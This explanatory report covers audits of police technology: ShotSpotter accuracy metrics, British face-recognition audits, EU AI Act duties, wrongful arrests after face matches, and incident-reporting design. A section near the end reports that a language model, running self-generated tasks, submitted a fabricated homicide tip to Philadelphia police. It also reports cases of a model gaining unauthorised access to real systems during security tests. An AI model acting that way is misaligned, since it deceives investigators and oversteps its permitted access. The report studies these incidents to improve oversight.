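ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect and locate gunfire. Software flags a suspicious sound, a company employee listens to it, and the police get an alert if the employee judges it to be a shot. Auditors in Chicago and New York examined police records to find out what happened after these alerts.

Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General counted 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%, for which officers recorded a likely gun-related crime. Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Excluding them raises the share to 10.9%, and if all of them had been gun crimes, it would be about 26%.

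The inspector general also matched 1,056 alerts to reports of police stops. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts and recovered at least one gun in 152 cases. Some officers' reports mentioned how often alerts occurred in an area rather than a particular alert. The inspector general concluded that the technology had changed how some officers saw and treated people in those areas, which a test of the microphones would not have revealed.

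The company, now called SoundThinking, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general relied on incomplete data and audited how police used the tool rather than how well it worked. This fairly describes the audit's limits. A gunman may drive away and leave no casings, so an alert can be correct even when police find no evidence.

Unreported gunfire is also hard to measure. The inspector general cites research that found residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of shootings. But the researchers used ShotSpotter data to count the shootings, so if some alerts were false, the true share was higher.

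### How 95% and 13% can both be correct

The company said in 2021 that ShotSpotter was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). The result depends on how the evaluator treats alerts that police can neither confirm nor rule out, which helps explain the gap between this figure and Chicago's 9%.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) gives the figures needed to compare the methods. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, found that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771.

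| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of alerts did police confirm as shootings? | 122 / 940 | 13% |
| What share of alerts did police not show to be false? | 893 / 940 | 95% |
| Of the alerts that police could settle, what share were shootings? | 122 / 169 | 72% |

A vendor that counts every alert as correct unless the police prove it wrong could report 95% for June, while an auditor who counts only confirmed shootings reports 13%. The share of alerts that were real gunshots lies between these figures if the police classified the settled cases correctly. A buyer who sees "97% accurate" should therefore ask how the vendor counted unconfirmed alerts.

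The police contract used yet another measure, with a target of 90%:

contract score = alerts / (alerts + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

This formula counts every alert as a success, even if the sound was a firework. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 known shootings that the system had missed or dismissed, which gives a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90%, even though the system would have detected no more shootings.

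A fairer detection rate would count only confirmed shootings, detected or missed. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses, for a contract score of 88%. In the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts citywide. If the same range applied to Manhattan's alerts in 2022, the system detected between 36% and 59% of known shootings there. Manhattan was the only borough that fell short of the contract target that year, so the detection rate elsewhere was probably higher.

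New York's police objected that investigators may confirm a shooting after officers have left the scene. The auditors replied that the police do not collect the data that would show how often this happens.

The police also say that alerts get officers to victims faster. The auditors found that officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after an emergency call about shots outdoors. This difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is much smaller than the five minutes suggested by public data, which compared alerts with calls about all kinds of serious incidents. The company took 43 seconds to send an alert, which reduces the advantage to 55 seconds, but callers also take time to pick up the phone, which increases it by an amount nobody has measured.

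Auditors can also misstate what their figures show. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Brad Lander, then the New York City Comptroller, said that the system sends police to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. His own audit supports that description for only 5% of the June alerts, and the other 82% were unconfirmed.

An independent test could settle much of this dispute. A city could fire guns into bullet traps and, separately, set off fireworks, without telling the company when or where. If the system detected 90 of 100 test shots, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 82% to 95%. The test would also show how often the company's reviewers mistake fireworks for gunfire, but not how many false alerts a whole city produces, because that also depends on how often people set off fireworks.

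### What the cities did next

The New York auditors recommended that the police not renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. The police disagreed, saying that losing the system could endanger the public. In February 2025 the Comptroller sent the renewal back because it broke procurement rules, for example by adding an optional extra year. The Comptroller's office did not base this decision on the audit, because it may check only procedure when it registers a contract.

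On 18 November 2026, Chicago's city council gave the city's head of procurement 30 days to choose a supplier to replace ShotSpotter or explain to council members why the city had not done so, according to *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026). Phoenix has kept its gunshot detection technology, though Buchanan (2026) notes in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that little data shows it is effective.

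A city that buys a replacement could avoid New York's problem by requiring the police to record the outcome of every alert and by setting separate targets for missed shootings and false alerts.

### Audits of face recognition in Britain

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, announced its first audit of police face recognition in August 2025, covering South Wales Police and Gwent Police (ICO, 2025). It then audited Essex Police, which had already paused its cameras, and Leicestershire Police.

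The ICO's *Leicestershire Police* (2026), dated 17 March, records that the force consented to the audit. The auditors examined searches that compare an image with an existing database, because the force was not using live cameras at the time. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports good practice and areas for improvement at the forces it audited.

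The ICO later published the lessons from five audited police forces. The forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator wants, among other things, clear records of where personal data comes from and who receives it, suitable sources for the images police search with, and checks for accuracy and bias.

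These audits can reveal that a force keeps images too long or has put nobody in charge, but they are a poor substitute for testing how often a search returns the wrong person. The ICO had already begun its audits when it learned of the racial bias that the National Physical Laboratory's tests had found in searches of the Police National Database.

The result of a governance audit also depends on its criteria. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a researcher at Cambridge University, had earlier audited three British police forces against her own ethical and legal standards. All three failed, according to Biometric Update's *‘Minimum ethical and legal standards’ urged for UK facial recognition*. She recommended banning police face recognition in public places. The ICO checks compliance with existing data protection law, so a force could satisfy the regulator and still fail her audit.

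### What the EU AI Act adds

From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Each body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must then notify the market surveillance authority.

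This assessment is useful preparation for an audit but is not one, because the body that wants to use the system writes it. In similar cases, that body can also rely on an earlier assessment by the provider. Article 27 does not require an error rate, so a police force could accurately describe the risk of false matches without knowing whether they happen once a year or once a day.

Critical infrastructure is exempt from Article 27, although discrimination can be a concern there too. A grid detector usually evaluates equipment rather than people, but an operator that has to choose which districts lose power first affects people unequally. The exemption means the operator does not have to record who would suffer most.

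Article 49 requires registration in an EU database. How much the public can see depends on the field.

| System | Where its registration goes |
|---|---|
| Tool that drafts judgments | Public section, with a summary of the court's rights assessment |
| Police face matcher or reoffending score | Non-public section, open only to the Commission and certain national authorities |
| Grid or water safety component | National register, outside the EU database |

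Police entries also contain less information, leaving out the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the rights assessment, so even the authorities have to ask for these separately. The Commission had proposed ending registration for systems whose providers consider them exempt from high-risk status, but the July 2026 amendment kept the requirement.

Market surveillance authorities have much wider access than the public. Under Article 74, providers must give them full access to documentation and to training and testing data. Authorities can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have found other checks insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents and ask for a technical test if the documents are not enough.

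These powers would allow a thorough audit of a reoffending score, but the Act does not set how often authorities must use them. They would not have helped auditors examine CAS or ShotSpotter, because the Act does not classify crime maps or gunshot detectors as high-risk.

### Does secrecy defeat audits?

Police and vendors have good reasons to keep some details secret. People who knew where the microphones were could avoid or destroy them, and a competitor could copy published code. Secrecy can also protect residents. At ShotSpotter's request, New York University's Policing Project examined the system's effect on privacy in 2019. Its recommendations included keeping sensor locations secret and resisting demands for recordings, because the microphones could pick up nearby voices.

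Critics answer that people cannot challenge a system without seeing how it works. Amnesty International complained that it was unclear how CAS arrived at its predictions. In Chicago, lawyers for local non-profit groups supported a defendant who wanted a court hearing on whether ShotSpotter alerts were reliable enough to use as evidence. When a defendant's case depends on one alert, it is of little use for the police to say that somebody has checked the system.

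The audits suggest that secrecy limits auditors less often than either side implies. The Dutch auditors saw the models they asked for and said that algorithms are often not black boxes to them. The exception was the passport photo checker, which a government office had outsourced without a clear agreement on access, something a better contract could have provided. As a result, the office did not know which variables the algorithm used and could not check for bias itself.

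Neither the New York audit nor the Chicago audit needed the source code, but missing outcome records limited both. In New York, the company did not disclose its sensors' exact locations, even to the police, which made it harder for the auditors to check whether the sensors were in the areas with the most shootings. They could still count alerts and confirmed shootings. Their main difficulty was that the police had not recorded later confirmations. In Chicago, one alert in six had no recorded outcome, so the range of possible results was wide.

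Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to explaining a system's errors than to counting them. Nobody could have found OxRec's swapped formulas by counting its recommendations, although a high error rate might have prompted someone to look for the cause.

One solution is to let auditors with security clearance inspect material that is withheld from the public. Article 78 of the EU AI Act does this for systems that police forces develop themselves. The technical documents stay on police premises, and only cleared staff from the market surveillance authority may read them. Outsiders still have to trust the auditors, so the authority should publish its methods, the number of cases it tested and the error rates it found. Publishing these would not help criminals avoid microphones.

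New York's police resisted even this kind of publication, arguing that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret it. The Comptroller's mistaken remark about backfires shows that this concern is reasonable, but anyone with the June figures can correct the remark. If the police had published only the contract score, no outsider could have noticed that it rewarded false alerts.

A defendant needs more than published averages. A court could let a defence expert hear the recording and examine the company's notes on the alert, while ordering the expert not to disclose sensor locations or code.

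## What incident records can and cannot show

An incident record starts with an event that someone noticed, such as the arrest of the wrong person, and works back to the system, whereas an audit starts with a system that someone has chosen to examine. Incident records can therefore reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they leave out any failure that went unnoticed.

An incident is an event in which an AI system's failure or use causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, it is an incident if a face search returns the wrong man and police arrest him, but a near miss if an officer checks his alibi first and drops the lead.

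The EU AI Act uses the term serious incident for an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because many of these systems only advise.

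### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × share of uses that cause harm × share of harms that someone notices and reports

A count of incidents alone cannot show how often a system causes harm, because incidents may go unreported and the number of uses is usually unknown. For example, 12 recorded wrongful arrests from a million face searches would mean a rate of about 1 in 83,000 searches if every wrongful arrest came to light, but about 1 in 8,300 if only a tenth did. A rising count may mean that the software got worse, that police used it more, or that more lawyers and journalists were looking for wrongful arrests.

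Detroit is one of the few places where the number of facial recognition searches is known, so known wrongful arrests can be expressed as a rate. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the city's police ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023. One of the 2023 searches led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who had nothing to do with the crime. The 2023 rate is therefore one known wrongful arrest in 100 searches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. Including 2021, which had no known wrongful arrests, makes it one in 236. Choosing a year because it contains a known case biases the rate upward, and undiscovered errors bias it downward.

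Detroit's facial recognition searches have since fallen by 91% after policy changes and a legal settlement, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That leaves roughly nine a year. Even if 5% of searches led to a wrongful arrest, there would be a 63% chance of none in a year with nine searches. A year without a wrongful arrest would therefore be weak evidence that the new policy works.

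### Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

Nobody keeps an official count of wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. The Washington Post had found at least eight by January 2025, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine as of March 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of the technology, counts more than a dozen in ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) gives the same figure.

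The totals probably differ because the compilers learned of cases at different times and used different criteria. Cases also take years to surface. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky in 2024, and a federal judge did not rule on his lawsuit until November 2026. Any count for the past two years is therefore likely to grow.

The cases are much more informative about police work. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* summarises the Post's examination of police records. Seventeen departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate matches. Of the 23 with detailed records, 15 had arrested people identified by AI without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. These are counts of departments, so they do not show how many arrests lacked such evidence, but they show that the practice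 was not confined to one force.

Officers failed to check alibis and ignored obvious physical differences between suspects and the people they detained. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. In another case, a man spent 17 months in jail, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

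A witness can make a false match look stronger than it is. Police often put the person found by the software in a photo line-up with five other people and ask a witness to choose. The ACLU of Minnesota explains that the software selects faces that resemble the suspect, so its candidate is likely to look more like the suspect than the other five do. A witness who picks the closest face will then tend to pick the software's candidate, even if the real offender is not in the line-up. The witness's choice is therefore not fully independent of the software's match.

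In August 2024, police arrested a Florida man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant, but prosecutors never charged him. Police had a facial recognition match from grainy surveillance images, and a restaurant employee had chosen his photo from a line-up. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that he lived more than 300 miles away and that a search of licence-plate scans had not placed his car near the scene. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the software gave a "93 percent match". A similarity score measures only how alike two images are, and a large database may contain several people who look that similar, but an officer could easily misread the score as a 93% chance that Dillon was the offender.

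Written rules do not necessarily prevent such arrests. Osorio's complaint says that his local police department's policy allowed officers to use face matches only as leads, but that the detective relied solely on a match to identify him as a cheque fraud suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge let the case proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling settles the legal standard at this stage of the case, but Osorio still has to prove his claims about what the detective did.

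Together, these cases are strong evidence that, before making an arrest, police need to corroborate a match with something other than a line-up built around it. One case can show that a safeguard can fail, and a dozen with similar failures are enough to justify changing the procedure, whatever the software's error rate.

The incident lists cannot provide that error rate because they leave out correct matches, false matches that officers rejected, and offenders whom the software missed. They also over-represent people who could prove their innocence. Osorio could show that he was elsewhere, but someone who was home alone might have pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and never appeared on any list.

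The lists also cannot measure bias. All three people known to have been wrongly arrested in Detroit after a false match are Black. About three-quarters of the city's residents are Black, so even if everyone faced the same risk, the chance that all three would be Black is more than 40%. False positive rates measured for each group, such as those for Britain's Police National Database, are much better evidence of bias.

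### A false tip from a system the police did not use

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Its developer, Anthropic, had told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a police website that collects tips on unsolved murders and filled in the form.

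Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the website gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

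Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable". They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

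Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases that had "minimal real-world impact". That fits what the police found, but only because the tip ended up in spam, which makes the event a near miss for the murder investigation. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned someone who happened to live on that street.

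No evaluation of police software would have prevented this incident, because the police had not bought the model and did not know it was using their website. A police force can reduce this kind of risk by testing how it receives information. For example, staff could submit invented tips and count how many reach a detective without anyone checking the source.

Anthropic could trace the tip because it had kept a log, but searching logs can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other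 cases as severe.

An incident rate is more useful when it counts only the runs in which the model could have done the harm. The first scan found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and a larger search found four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The lower rate doesn't show that the model was safer than the first scan suggested. The larger search covered many kinds of work, and the model had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access.

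### What the EU AI Act requires after a sale

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale. The provider must write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
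|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread breach of EU law affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authority before changing the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

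If a deployer such as a police force, court or grid operator identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. These duties take effect with the rest of the high-risk rules, which apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

The deadlines are strict, but they limit only the time between noticing an incident and reporting it. If the Philadelphia tip had been a serious incident under these rules, the first 72 days would not have counted toward the 15-day limit, and Anthropic's notice nine days later would have met it. Early detection depends on the monitoring that Article 72 requires, and the Act largely lets the provider decide how thorough that monitoring should be.

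The definition also leaves gaps. Taken literally, "irreversible" excludes most power cuts, because power is eventually restored. A blackout that kills a patient on a home ventilator would still count as a death, but one that leaves a district without electricity for a cold night might not appear in any report. A wrongful arrest usually causes no death or injury, so it counts only if it involves a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and police who followed every rule may have nothing to report.

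The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents, with a reporting form, in September 2025. The form will make reports easier to compare, but authorities will still see only events that meet the definition of a serious incident, which excludes near misses.

Police may also withhold sensitive operational data from the provider. This can protect an ongoing investigation or an informant, but the provider may then lack what it needs to find the cause of an incident, such as the search image. The authority should at least receive the software version, the threshold and the image quality, because none of these identifies an informant.

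Even regulators may have to ask how many incidents have occurred. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including their number and where they had affected the EU.

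### News databases and aviation reports

Public databases collect AI incidents mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database has human editors who group reports into incidents, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a monitor with AI-generated summaries of news stories. Both can show what has gone wrong elsewhere. For example, a court that plans to buy a drafting tool can search them for failures to test for.

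Counting the entries is much less useful. Entry 896 in the AI Incident Database covers many arrests by different police forces over several years. It names seven people as harmed, although the database's *Statewide facial recognition systems* says the incident involved at least eight. Counting entries would therefore treat at least eight arrests as one incident. Adding up the people named in each entry would count one man twice, because a separate entry also names him.

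The number of news reports is no better as a measure of harm. Entry 896 rests on a single report, while the AI Incident Database lists 16 for one case in which a Claude model got into a company's systems during a security test. Automated summaries can also merge separate events. OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026) combines the case of a Baltimore student whom a camera system wrongly flagged as carrying a gun with that of a Tennessee grandmother jailed after a false face match. The two events involved different technologies and police forces.

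Aviation has a better system for reporting incidents. A 2014 EU regulation requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report listed events that may endanger safety, normally within 72 hours. Their employers must then report these events to the authorities within another 72 hours.

| | AI news databases | Aviation reporting in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Journalists, campaigners and volunteers | Staff and companies that the law obliges to report |
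| What they report | Mostly harm that reached the news | Accidents and near misses on a published list |
| Who investigates | Usually nobody, beyond the original reporters | The company, and independent investigators for accidents and the worst near misses |
| Number of uses | Unknown | Known, because authorities and airlines count flights |

In aviation, a "serious incident" is an event that nearly became an accident, whereas under the EU AI Act it is one that has already caused harm. Aviation authorities can therefore learn from a near-collision between two aircraft, but an AI authority may not hear about a detector that missed a fault until a later miss causes harm.

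Aviation law also generally bars employers from punishing staff for what they report, except in cases such as deliberate misconduct. Without such protection, a detective who arrested the wrong person would have good reason to keep quiet about how it happened. An aviation event may also have several witnesses. If two planes pass too close together, both crews and a controller should report it, so a missing report stands out. In a face recognition case, by contrast, the person arrested may not know that the police used software.

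Aviation is an imperfect comparison because a plane crash is hard to hide and flying involves fewer organisations than policing. Aviation reports can also increase because staff have become more willing to make them. But investigators can calculate accident rates because they know the number of flights, and compulsory reports of near misses provide information before anyone dies. An AI reporting system could copy both features even if it never became as complete as aviation's.

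### A log that gives a rate

A police force can measure its own errors without a new law. For example, it could log every search of its face database for a year and follow each case for another year.

| Logged event | Number |
|---|---|
| Searches (uses) | 10,000 |
| Candidates passed to an investigator (alerts) | 2,000 |
| Candidates ruled out before any arrest | 700 |
| Candidates dropped without a conclusion | 1,000 |
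| Arrests (actions) | 300 |
| Arrests later confirmed by independent evidence | 240 |
| Arrests later found to be of the wrong person (corrections) | 6 |
| Arrests still unresolved | 54 |

The force now knows that 6 of its 300 arrests, or 2%, were of the wrong person, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. That interval accounts only for chance, not for the 54 arrests that remain unresolved. If all 54 were also wrong, the share would be 20%, so the missing outcomes add more uncertainty than the small sample does, as they did in the audits of gunshot detectors. Reviewing the 54 files would improve the estimate more than logging another year of searches in the same way.

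The same six errors are only 0.06% of searches, and a vendor might prefer that figure. As with the London cameras, both shares are correct, so the force should publish both, along with the counts.

The near misses measure how well the checks work. Investigators ruled out 700 wrong candidates and arrested six, so they caught 99.2% of the errors they know about. If that rate fell to 97% the next year with the same number of wrong candidates, there would be about 21 wrongful arrests. A falling rate could be a sign that officers were trusting the software too much, even if the algorithm had not changed.

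Some wrongful arrests will look like correct ones in the log. The force can estimate how many it has missed by comparing two lists compiled separately. Suppose defence lawyers know of four wrongful arrests from the same year, three of which are among the force's six. The lawyers' list suggests that the force finds about three in four errors, which gives an estimated total of:

6 × 4 / 3 = 8 wrongful arrests

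Together, the two lists contain seven different cases, and an eighth is probably missing from both. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It is probably also too low, because arrests that police can easily recognise as wrong, such as those with a firm alibi, are easy for lawyers to recognise too.

The log cannot show how many offenders the software missed. To measure that, the force has to use seeding, as with live cameras, by running test searches for people it knows are in the database. The force should also keep a similar log for arrests that began with an eyewitness or an anonymous tip. If 5% of those arrests were of the wrong person, a 2% error rate for face searches would be an improvement, provided the two kinds of case were similar. If only 0.5% were, the force would have good reason to restrict the searches.
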